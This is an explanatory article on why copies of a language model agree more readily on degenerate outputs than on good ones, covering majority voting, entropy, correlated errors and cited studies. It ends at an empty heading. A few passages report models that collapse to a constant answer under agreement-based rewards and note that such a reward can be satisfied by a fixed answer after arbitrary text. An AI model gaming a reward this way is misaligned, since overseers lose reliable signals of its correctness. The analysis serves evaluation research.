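# Why degenerate outputs are easier for multiple model instances to agree on

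## Sampling, voting and degenerate outputs

Researchers and engineers often use agreement between instances of a language model as a stand-in for correctness, because it needs no answer key. An instance is one run of a model, either an independent sample or a copy conversing with other copies. The agreement rate is the probability that two instances give outputs that count as the same. In practice, people run a model several times on one question, and if most runs give the same answer, they treat that as a reason to trust it.

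Suppose ten samples from one model all give 391 as the product of 17 and 23, which is correct. Ten samples from another model all give 0, as they would for any other problem. The agreement rate is 1 in both cases. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) includes two outputs from a real model like the second one, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that was rewarded in training for matching the majority of its own samples. On a question about a sugar solution and another about a spinning wheel, the model's written reasoning reached the right result, but its final answer was 0. A degenerate output is one that, like these final answers, carries little or no information about the task.

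### From a model to a distribution of answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that sampling turns the model's output into a probability distribution and picks a token from it at random. The new token joins the text, and the process repeats. This gives every possible reply a probability. Adding up the probabilities of all replies that end in the same final answer gives a distribution over answers, and agreement between instances depends on that distribution.

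Temperature controls how random the draws are. It divides the scores before they become probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Take three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, a setting known as greedy decoding. Ten greedy runs should therefore agree on anything at all, and their agreement is no evidence about the answer. (In practice, Thinking Machines note, commercial services still return varying outputs at temperature 0.)

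Several companies no longer give users this control. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove temperature from their requests, along with two settings that restrict the draw to the most likely tokens. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists the same change for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone measuring agreement between instances of these models has to accept the amount of randomness the provider has chosen.

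### Deciding when two answers are the same

Two long replies to the same question almost never match word for word, so a program extracts a final answer from each, puts it into a standard form and compares only that. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) gives a typical set of rules for numerical answers. The program looks for a number in a marked box, then for a phrase such as "the answer is", then for a number at the end of the text. Failing those, it takes the last number anywhere in the reply. If no rule applies, the researchers leave the run out.

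These rules often fail. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested 36 models on 15 tasks and asked each model to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. On open-form mathematics, the program could not read the endings of more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's replies and about 20% of Qwen-3 32B's. A program can also treat equivalent answers as different, such as "2.00" and "2$". Errors like these make instances look more divided than they are. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a test with four options, but only four once replies that matched no option were removed.

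Answer extraction can also hide degenerate outputs or cause them to be counted as agreement. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a hand check of 500 replies in which extraction failed 1.3% of the time. Of those failures, 47% contained several contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% were outputs such as one character repeated endlessly. The researchers excluded such replies from their accuracy figures. Excluding them from an agreement rate makes the model seem more reliable than it is, while labeling them all "no answer" makes ten broken replies count as a unanimous result.

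### Self-consistency and debate

The habit of trusting agreement owes a lot to self-consistency, a method that Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They prompt the model with a few worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. They then sample many reasoning chains for the same question, at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7, instead of the single greedy chain used in earlier work. They ignore the reasoning in each chain and return the most common final answer. This is a majority vote in a loose sense, since the winner needs only more votes than any other answer and can have well under half.

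The rationale, which Wang and colleagues put forward as a hypothesis, is that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do, even when their steps differ. In one of their examples, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem asks how far apart the stops are. The greedy chain ignores the second stop, subtracts 20 from 60 and gets 40. One sampled chain subtracts both 20 and 15 from 60 and gets 25. Another places the second stop at mile 45, subtracts 20, and also gets 25.

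With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. These were strong results for the time. On GSM8K, the share of samples that matched the winning answer correlated highly with accuracy, and the researchers suggested using that share as a measure of the model's uncertainty. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the chain did no better than counting votes equally (74.1% against 74.4%), because the model gave its chains similar probabilities. So the gain came from how the answers were distributed, and hardly at all from the model's ability to tell good chains from bad ones.

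That makes the scatter of wrong answers essential. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a model that is right only 30% of the time can still win the vote if its wrong answers are diverse. If three of ten samples give the correct answer, 25, it wins as long as no other answer gets more than two votes. If four of the wrong samples give 40, the vote returns 40. When the most likely answer is wrong, more samples only reinforce the wrong vote, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) explains, so the guide is too generous in listing steady improvement with more samples as a property of the method.

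*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced multi-agent debate, in which several instances answer separately, then discuss their answers and reasoning until they agree on one. Because each instance reads what the others wrote, their final answers are no longer independent samples.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For answers a with probabilities p(a), it is H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), in units called bits. The entropy of ten samples depends only on how they split:

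| How ten samples split | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| All ten the same | 0 |
| Nine and one | 0.47 |
| Seven, two and one | 1.16 |
| Five and five | 1 |
| All ten different | 3.32 |

Entropy ignores the content of the answers. Ten samples that all answer 391 have an entropy of zero, and so do ten that all answer 0. Both sets also have an agreement rate of 1, because the agreement rate is the sum of the squared probabilities and ignores content too. The entropy estimate is also rough, since ten samples can never give more than 3.32 bits, however varied the model's answers really are.

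Easy questions should produce low entropy, so low entropy alone is not a fault. Althoubi cites measurements by Ghosal and colleagues (2025), who found average answer entropies of 0.02 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 0.23 on GSM8K. In Althoubi's own tests, the reasoning models solved about 95% to 96% of MATH-500 with a single sample, which left little room for answers to differ. Falling entropy during training is also ambiguous, since it may only mean that the model has become more confident at its task.

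Whether instances should give the same output depends on the user's request. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort tasks into eight types on this basis. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, which every instance should give, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many. A model asked to roll an imaginary die should not always roll a four. If the user asks how many divisors 196 has, instances can use different methods but should all reach the same answer.

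### Forms of degenerate output

The simplest degenerate output is a constant answer, like the 0 from Qwen2.5-3B. Training can produce it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the kind of training involved, which rewards a sample for matching the majority answer whether or not that answer is correct.

A model in a repetition loop writes the same text over and over and may never reach an answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a reply as looping if any 30-gram (a stretch of 30 consecutive units of text) appears in it at least 20 times. With greedy decoding on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its replies, and its larger teacher model, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. Hard problems caused more loops than easy ones (51% against 13% for the smaller model).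 Looping decreased as temperature rose, which fits the advice in Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* to leave temperature at 1.0 because lower values may cause looping.

One explanation from Pipis and colleagues also helps explain why uninformative outputs become more likely in the first place. Suppose that in the training data the correct next step follows 70% of the time, and an easy step that makes no progress, such as restating a known fact, follows 30% of the time. The correct step differs from case to case, and a model that cannot tell which of five candidates is correct spreads the 70% evenly over them, giving each 14%. The easy step is the same in every case, so it keeps its 30%. This makes it the model's most probable option, and greedy decoding picks it every time, even though the correct step was more common in the data.

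A stock reply is harder to recognise as degenerate. When Jain and colleagues sampled replies to "Write a metaphor involving time", the models defaulted to rivers. One river metaphor is a good response. The problem appears only when the user asks again or when many users ask, and it is a matter of degree because the reply is still about time.

Conversations between instances can also settle into fixed patterns. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and found that each model, when it debated itself, drifted towards its own characteristic style. They also cite a more extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which over 90% of conversations between instances of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, with a very small vocabulary by the end. The patterns in the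 debates were much milder, and the endpoints still varied with the topic, so a conversation can have a recognisable style without being degenerate.

### Concentration, collapse and shared error

Concentration within a question means that most samples for that question give the same answer, right or wrong, while collapse across questions means that the same output appears whatever the question is. An agreement rate computed one question at a time measures concentration but can't detect collapse, because it doesn't compare answers to different questions.

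Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of how reasoning deteriorates when AI agents learn from rewards, separate the two with a standard identity: H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X). Here X is the input and Z the output. H(Z) is the entropy of the outputs pooled over all inputs, and H(Z|X) is the average entropy within one input. The remaining term, I(X;Z), is the mutual information, which measures how much an output reveals about the input that produced it. They apply this to reasoning text, but it works for final answers too. Imagine four equally frequent questions whose correct answers are 4, 9, 15 and 22, and four models:

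| Model | Answers to the four questions | H(Z\|X) | H(Z) | I(X;Z) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 4, 9, 15, 22 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Constant | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistently wrong | 5, 8, 14, 23 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Guessing | Each time one of 4, 9, 15, 22 at random | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The correct, constant and consistently wrong models all have perfect agreement within each question. Mutual information identifies the constant model and also the guessing model, whose answers vary within each question but don't depend on the question. Wang, Gui and colleagues call the equivalent failure in reasoning text "template collapse". But the consistently wrong model has the same agreement and mutual information as the correct one.

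That model makes shared errors, which are wrong answers that several instances give together more often than independent mistakes would produce. A shared error can depend entirely on the question, as Henry's 40 miles does. If his trip were 70 miles long, the same oversight would give 50, so the wrong answer follows the numbers in the problem as closely as the correct one does. Althoubi drew pairs of wrong answers to the same MATH-500 problem from Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on, and the two answers were identical about half the time (0.509). Althoubi also cites Tan and colleagues (2025), who drew fifteen samples per question and used the term "self-consistent error" for the limiting case, in which all fifteen match the greedy answer in meaning and are wrong.

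## Why concentrated outputs agree more often

Correct answers, constant answers and shared errors all raise the agreement rate in the same way, because the rate depends only on how a model divides its probability among the possible answers. Suppose a model gives answer a with probability p(a), and two instances answer independently. The chance that both give a is p(a) × p(a). They can match on any answer, so the agreement rate A is the sum over all of them:

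A = Σ p(a)²

According to *Near-optimal algorithms for private estimation and sequential testing of collision probability* (2025), ecologists call this quantity the Simpson index and use it to measure species diversity, while economists call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and use it to measure competition between firms. The quantity equals 1 when one answer has all the probability, and 1/k when k answers are equally likely. For larger groups, *Finite-Resolution Information from Collision Statistics* (2026) gives Σ p(a)ⁿ as the probability that n independent samples all match.

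With few samples, summing the squares of the observed shares overstates agreement, because it also compares each sample with itself. If ten samples split seven, two and one, the squared shares add up to 0.54. But the ten samples form 45 distinct pairs, of which 22 match, and 22/45 (about 0.49) is an unbiased estimate of A.

### Entropy, labels and pairs of models

The negative logarithm of the agreement rate A is an entropy, H₂ = −log A. *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off* (2026) calls it the collision entropy, though it is more commonly called the Rényi entropy of order 2. With natural logarithms, A = exp(−H₂). The Shannon entropy H is the average of −log p(a), while H₂ is −log of the average p(a), so H is at least H₂ by Jensen's inequality. The agreement rate is therefore at least exp(−H), or 2^(−H) if H is in bits.

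Low entropy therefore guarantees high agreement. If the entropy is one bit, the agreement rate is at least 0.5. The average entropies that Ghosal and colleagues measured imply average agreement rates of at least 0.98 on MATH-500 and 0.79 on GSM8K.

However, instances of a model can agree often even when its entropy is high. A model that gives one stock reply half the time and otherwise picks at random from 1,024 other replies has an entropy of 6 bits, the same as a model that picks evenly among 64 replies. Two instances of the second model would agree 1.6% of the time, but two instances of the first would agree 25% of the time, almost always on the stock reply.

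Swapping the labels of the answers changes neither the entropy nor the agreement rate. A model that gives the right answer with probability 0.7 and three wrong ones with probability 0.1 each has the same agreement rate as a model that gives one wrong answer with probability 0.7 and the other three answers, including the right one, with probability 0.1 each. The squared probabilities add up to the same total in both cases. Training rewards for agreement have the same property. Hwang and Hwang (2026) note in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that the two usual versions depend only on how many samples gave each answer and treat all answers alike.

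For two different models, with probabilities p and q, the agreement rate is Σ p(a)q(a). Collapse produces agreement only if both models collapse onto the same output. If one model always answers 0 and another always answers 1, instances of the same model always agree, but the two models never agree with each other. The favoured output matters even when neither model has fully collapsed. If two models each give one of four options a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1, they agree 52% of the time when they favour the same option and 16% of the time when they favour different ones, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing.

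Different models can share defaults, so agreement between them is not necessarily safer evidence than agreement between copies of one model. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models 10,000 strings of random characters, each followed by an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet several pairs of models agreed more often than expected by chance, with correlations as high as 0.35.

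### Varied text, identical answers

The probabilities in these formulas are those of the outputs a program compares. If it compares only final answers, variety elsewhere in the reply has no effect. For example, a model might write one of 1,000 equally likely explanations and always end with 0. Two instances then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing the same explanation, but they always give the same answer. The entropy of the full text is H(text) = H(answer) + H(text | answer). Here H(text) is about 10 bits and H(answer) is zero, and only H(answer) affects agreement on answers. A model rewarded for agreeing can therefore write random text before a fixed answer without losing reward.

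Extracting answers can raise the agreement rate but not lower it, since identical texts yield identical answers and different texts may too. It also means that a more random setting need not produce more varied answers. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of model-question pairs. They concluded that the extra samples differed mostly in surface form.

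The rate of chance agreement also depends on the number of possible answers. Two instances that guess at random agree half the time on yes/no questions and a quarter of the time on four-option questions, so an agreement rate of 0.6 is much less impressive on a yes/no test. Scores that subtract chance agreement correct for this.

### A solver and a constant answerer

On a test with four options per question, suppose a solver picks the right option with probability 0.7 and each wrong one with probability 0.1. It agrees with a copy of itself with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. A model that always picks option A always agrees with its copy, and scores 25% if the right answers are spread evenly across the four options. Improving the solver to 90% accuracy raises its agreement rate to 0.81, and it would need perfect accuracy to match the model that always picks A.

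Most of the solver's agreement is on the right answer (0.49 out of 0.52). This is why agreement works as evidence at all. It depends, however, on the solver's errors falling evenly on the wrong options:

| Accuracy | Agreement if errors spread evenly | Agreement if all errors fall on one option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.82 |

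A model that is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong option has the same agreement rate as the solver. Nobody could tell the two apart from that rate, although a majority vote would usually be right with the solver and wrong with the other model.

Real errors are far from evenly spread across the wrong options. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, Althoubi found that two wrong answers from the same Qwen3 model matched between 61% and 77% of the time, compared with 33% for an even spread. A 77% match rate among errors would raise the agreement rate of a model with 70% accuracy only from 0.52 to 0.56, because two of its answers are seldom both wrong. For a model with 40% accuracy, it would raise the agreement rate from 0.28 to 0.44, and 63% of the matching pairs would be wrong.

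The calculation also assumes that instances draw their answers independently. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested this on batches of samples whose most common answer was wrong. They estimated a model's preferences on each question from its other batches, simulated independent draws with those preferences, and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the real agreement. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME, while a simulation with evenly spread errors reproduced only 34% to 55%. The rest may come from preferences that shift between batches, since allowing for such shifts raised the simulated agreement above the real level. The GPT-4.1 samples came from a different experimental set-up, so the difference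 between GPT-4.1 and the other models may not be real.

### Why defaults have an advantage

The main argument that degenerate outputs are more concentrated than good ones is that every instance must get the details right to agree on a good answer, but not to agree on a default such as a constant answer or a stock phrase. The argument also assumes that open tasks have many good outputs but few defaults.

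The more details an answer depends on, the less likely two instances are to both get it right. If an answer depends on ten details, and an instance gets each right with probability 0.95, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time. Two instances both succeed about 36% of the time. With twenty details, both succeed about 13% of the time.

A default doesn't depend on such a chain of conditions. A model can produce it without using the question, so its probability need not fall as questions get harder. It may even rise if the model produces the default whenever it fails to find an answer. The repetition loops that Pipis and colleagues studied were more common on hard problems than on easy ones, which fits this pattern. But this applies only to models that have a default. A model that guesses at random when stuck agrees with its copies less on hard questions.

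The number of good outputs matters even more. If a model gives one of 100 equally likely good replies 80% of the time and the same stock reply the other 20%, the chance that two instances match on a good reply is 100 × 0.008² = 0.0064, and the chance that they match on the stock reply is 0.2² = 0.04. The stock reply therefore accounts for 86% of matches. Keeping only the replies on which two instances agree would raise the share of degenerate replies from 20% to 86%.

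Naming a fictional character is one such open task. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) measures how often two randomly chosen characters in a model's stories have the same name. It then splits this repeat rate between the model's known favourites (names with a baseline frequency of at least 2%) and all other names. Thousands of names would suit most characters, so a high repeat rate can only come from a few favourites. The most common name's share must be at least as large as the repeat rate.

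The argument weakens when the correct answer is also the one that instances are most likely to agree on. Instances that get every step of 17 × 23 right all arrive at 391, while those that make mistakes may make different ones. If a model is right only 30% of the time and gives each of 70 wrong answers 1% of the time, two instances agree just 9.7% of the time, but 93% of those agreements are on the right answer.

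Right answers often win votes with less than half of the samples. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. The right answer was the most common answer on 45% of the problems, but it made up more than half of the samples on only 20%.

In such tasks, having to get details right makes instances agree on the truth less often, but it doesn't make any particular wrong answer more likely. Agreement on the truth is also favoured because there is only one right answer, while errors are spread over many wrong ones. Default answers are still easy to produce, but that matters only if the model gives one of them often enough. If the model above also answered 0 to everything 20% of the time, 391 would still be its most common answer, but at 40% it would not be. The argument therefore applies fully to open tasks,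 but on tasks with one right answer it holds only if some default or tempting mistake is more likely than the truth.

Comparing answers from different models can further help identify correct ones if the models make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used consensus among several models to choose between 12 candidate answers from Qwen3-235B. On every benchmark that left room for improvement, this beat all the other selection methods that had no access to the answer key. On the benchmark with the widest gap, it reached 56.7%, against 36.7% for self-consistency. The paper attributes the gain to errors that are only weakly related across models.

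### Adding votes to a wrong majority

Majority voting turns a small lead into a near-certain win. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.5, the right answer with 0.4 and another wrong answer with 0.1. A single sample is right 40% of the time. As the number of samples grows, their shares settle towards 50%, 40% and 10%, and the leading wrong answer wins more and more reliably. The last column of this table gives the chance that two separate votes of the same size produce the same winner (with random choice in a tie):

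| Samples in the vote | Chance that the right answer wins | Chance that two votes agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 42% |
| 25 | 30% | 58% |
| 100 | 14% | 75% |
| 400 | 2% | 97% |

Accuracy heads for zero while agreement heads for 1. An engineer who watched only the stability of the result would see steady improvement.

Li and Long (2026) prove in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* that if the leading wrong answer has probability u and the right answer has probability v, the right answer wins a vote of N samples with probability at most (1 − (√u − √v)²)^N. In the example, this is about 0.9944^N. The bound is loose for small votes, but at 1,000 samples it guarantees a success rate below 0.4%. A similar bound shows that the error rate falls just as fast when the right answer is in the lead.

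As Bay and Yearick point out, the chance that at least one sample is right still rises with more samples. In the example, ten samples include the right answer 99.4% of the time, but counting votes cannot pick it out.

Li and Long measured how often wrong answers outvoted the right one, using nine samples per problem on MATH-500. This happened on 28.4% of the problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but was outvoted on 6.6% of all problems. In the other cases where wrong answers won, the right answer never appeared in the nine samples, so no method of choosing among them could have helped.

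### How many votes correlated voters are worth

The classical argument for majority voting is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter chooses between two options, is right with probability above 0.5 and errs independently of the others, the majority grows more accurate as voters join, and its accuracy approaches 1. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters and 90% with nine. If each voter's probability of being right is below 0.5, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. With nine voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time.

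For repeated samples, the condition has to hold on each question, not just on average. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of two-option questions and 40% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 65%, but majority voting over enough samples lowers it to 50%, because the majority is wrong on every question in the harder half. With more than two options, the right answer only has to be more common than each of the others.

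Independence is the harder condition to meet when the voters are different models. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several people from one household, whose answers tend to be alike. Their standard correction, due to Kish, treats N correlated votes as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between two voters' correctness. N_eff equals N when r = 0 and falls to 1 when r = 1. As voters join, N_eff approaches a ceiling of 1/r. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this ceiling for panels of models that judge other models' work.

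In their largest votes, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled 25 samples from each of five models. If r were 0.35, those 125 votes would count as about 2.8 independent votes, and a million would count as about 2.9. This is only an illustration, because 0.35 is the highest correlation they found between models on random strings, not a correlation between errors on real questions. Measured error correlations can be higher. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports 0.96 for the trading recommendations of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, which means three votes counted as 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% for independent voters. The formulas imply that each model alone was right about 60% of the time, so voting did not improve accuracy.

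When a right answer loses the vote, that does not by itself prove that the models' errors are correlated. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) held debates between three models from different companies and found that the lone dissenter was right in 25.5% of the cases that ended two against one. They attribute this to correlated errors, but three independent voters who are each right 74.5% of the time would produce the same share on two-option questions.

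The formula is also easy to misapply when all the votes come from one model. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies it to repeated attempts at competition mathematics, counting eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 as 2.6 independent votes. This can mislead because, as Bay and Yearick show, samples from a fixed model at fixed settings are practically independent on any one question, with a measured correlation of about 0.0007. A large correlation appears only when researchers pool many questions, because some are easy and others hard. That correlation limits how precisely repeated samples can estimate a model's benchmark score, but a vote on a single question fails because a wrong answer is the most likely one. In the 50/40/10 example, the votes are fully independent, and adding more still makes the result worse.

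For single questions, Bay and Yearick use the effective number of answers, 1/Σ p(a)², which is 1 divided by the agreement rate. It is 2.4 in the 50/40/10 example and had a median of about 13 in their Llama-3.2-1B data. They suggest that the effective number is roughly how many samples a vote needs to settle, but the 50/40/10 vote needs hundreds because its two leading answers are so close. The effective number also can't be used to tell whether the leading answer is right.

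### When unanimity is suspicious

Unanimous evidence can lower confidence in a conclusion if a hidden fault could have produced the agreement. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculate this effect for a police line-up. Based on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and about 13% of the time if he is innocent. They also assume that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt rises for the first three unanimous witnesses and then falls, without ever reaching 95%. Ten witnesses in a fair line-up would all pick a guilty suspect only about once in 700 cases, so ten identifications in a row point mainly to a biased line-up. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud, under which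 a defendant went free if the judges of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, condemned him unanimously.

The same calculation works for instances of a model. Assume a 5% chance of a shared failure that makes all instances give the same answer. Otherwise each instance is right 80% of the time, independently of the rest. Ten instances then agree on the right answer with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, and the chance that all ten agree on a wrong one is negligible. By Bayes' rule:

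P(failure | ten agree) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.107) ≈ 0.33

For twenty instances, 0.8²⁰ is about 0.012, and the probability of a failure rises to 0.82.

Suppose that the question has two options and that a shared failure always gives the wrong answer, though it need not. One instance is then right with probability 0.76. If three instances all agree, their answer is right with probability 0.89, but this falls to 0.67 for ten instances and 0.18 for twenty. After the third instance, each additional vote for the same answer makes that answer less likely to be right.

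This result depends heavily on the assumed 80%. On an easy question, where each instance is right 99% of the time, twenty instances would all be right 82% of the time without any failure, so their unanimity would raise the probability of a failure only from 5% to 6%. A model's average accuracy isn't enough to determine how informative unanimity is, because a model could average 80% by always being right on four questions out of five and always wrong on the fifth. Its instances would then agree on every question, and their unanimity would not be evidence for or against a failure. Unanimity is a warning sign mainly on hard questions and open tasks, where independent instances would normally differ.

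In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and matched the majority of 100 human annotators on 90.9% of those, compared with 72.0% of all items. Unanimity was therefore useful evidence on this task, but weaker than it would have been from independent voters of the same accuracy, who would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous.

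## How often agreeing answers are right

Researchers test how well agreement indicates correctness by sampling a model repeatedly on questions with known answers and checking how often the high-agreement answers are right. That rate means little unless it is compared with the model's overall accuracy. If a model gets 90% of a test right and its unanimous answers are right 91% of the time, unanimity adds almost no information.

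### Repeated samples from one model

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 students collected for a graduate computer science course. For each question, a student drew 50 samples at a temperature of 1.0 from models in OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4.1 family (nano, mini and the full GPT-4.1, which Ding treats as the frontier model). The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and from AIME, where every answer is a whole number. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 samples that gave the most common answer. A share of 0.8 corresponds to a pairwise agreement rate of about 0.64 to 0.68.

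Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation between this share and the correctness of the most common answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. (It would be 0 if the two were unrelated.) All twelve correlations were positive, so agreement always carried some information, but how much depended heavily on the model. These are the results for GPQA-Diamond, where an entry is one student's set of 50 samples for one question:

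| Model | Entries with a share of 0.8 or more | Right, all entries | Right, entries at 0.8 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most often, yet 48% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Keeping only those answers would have raised its accuracy by four points, compared with 12 to 14 points for the mini model. Only about 35% of GPT-4.1's low-agreement answers were right (calculated from the table), but there were too few of them for the filter to remove many errors. Ding suggests that training on human preferences may have concentrated the model's probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate, but did not test this.

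The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions and a single prompt. On 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 again had a higher average share than the mini model (0.89 against 0.82), and both were 48% accurate.

Different students also found many of the same confident errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 found a share of at least 0.8 with at most 30% of the samples correct. More samples or a reworded prompt would probably not have exposed these errors.

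Part of the agreement depended on the position of the options. Ding sampled answers to 48 questions, each with its options in the original order and in two shuffled orders. A model that chooses an option for its content should choose the same content when its letter changes. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions for the mini model and 56% for GPT-4.1. Some of the changes may have occurred because two options were nearly tied. But both models also showed a mild form of collapse across questions, choosing D only about 15% of the time, whatever its content, when an even spread would give 25%.

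Ding then ran a smaller check on three newer Anthropic models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, reached an agreement share of 0.8 on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. Opus was also slightly less accurate overall (58% against 63%), but the difference is only two or three questions.

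### Why voting can hurt most questions but help on average

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna compared a single sample with a vote of 64 samples on all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. The two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, are small models from 2024 without special training in reasoning. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

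Both results can hold because voting lowers accuracy on more questions than it raises it on, but the gains are larger. Suppose there are ten questions with four options each. On six of them, the right answer gets 25% of the samples and a wrong answer leads. On the other four, the right answer leads with 50%. A single sample is right 35% of the time on average. With enough votes, accuracy falls to zero on the first six questions and rises to 100% on the other four, which raises the average to 40%.

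On any one question, voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 points, because a right answer that isn't the most common has at most half of the samples. Voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points if the right answer is the most common of four answers, with just over 25% of the samples. The largest losses Bahuguna measured were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

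The shares of harmed questions also make the harm look worse than it is. If the vote is right on about 37% of the questions, it is wrong on about 63%, and it lowers accuracy on each of those unless the right answer never appeared among the samples. Voting will therefore lower accuracy on most questions for any model this weak on a test, including many questions it had little chance of answering correctly anyway. Voting is still the better choice for someone who must use the same method for every question, if the extra computation is not a concern, but it is risky to treat the vote as confirmation of a particular answer.

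In Bahuguna's results, when at least 75% of the samples agreed, the most common answer was right on 52.5% of the questions for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Qwen's figure is well above its overall accuracy of 36.9%, while Llama's is slightly below the 30.4% it achieved when fewer than half of its samples agreed. Llama reached at least 75% agreement on only 35 questions, too few to show that more agreement made its answers worse, but they give no sign that agreement helped. Llama was close to random guessing on this test, so it had little knowledge for agreement to reflect.

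The model's confidence at the moment of answering didn't help to choose between samples either. Bahuguna compared the probabilities of the option letters at the point where Qwen wrote its answer, in samples that went against the majority. The chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times more probable than the next most probable one. The written reasoning had apparently settled the answer by then, whether or not the answer was right.

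### Pooling votes from several models

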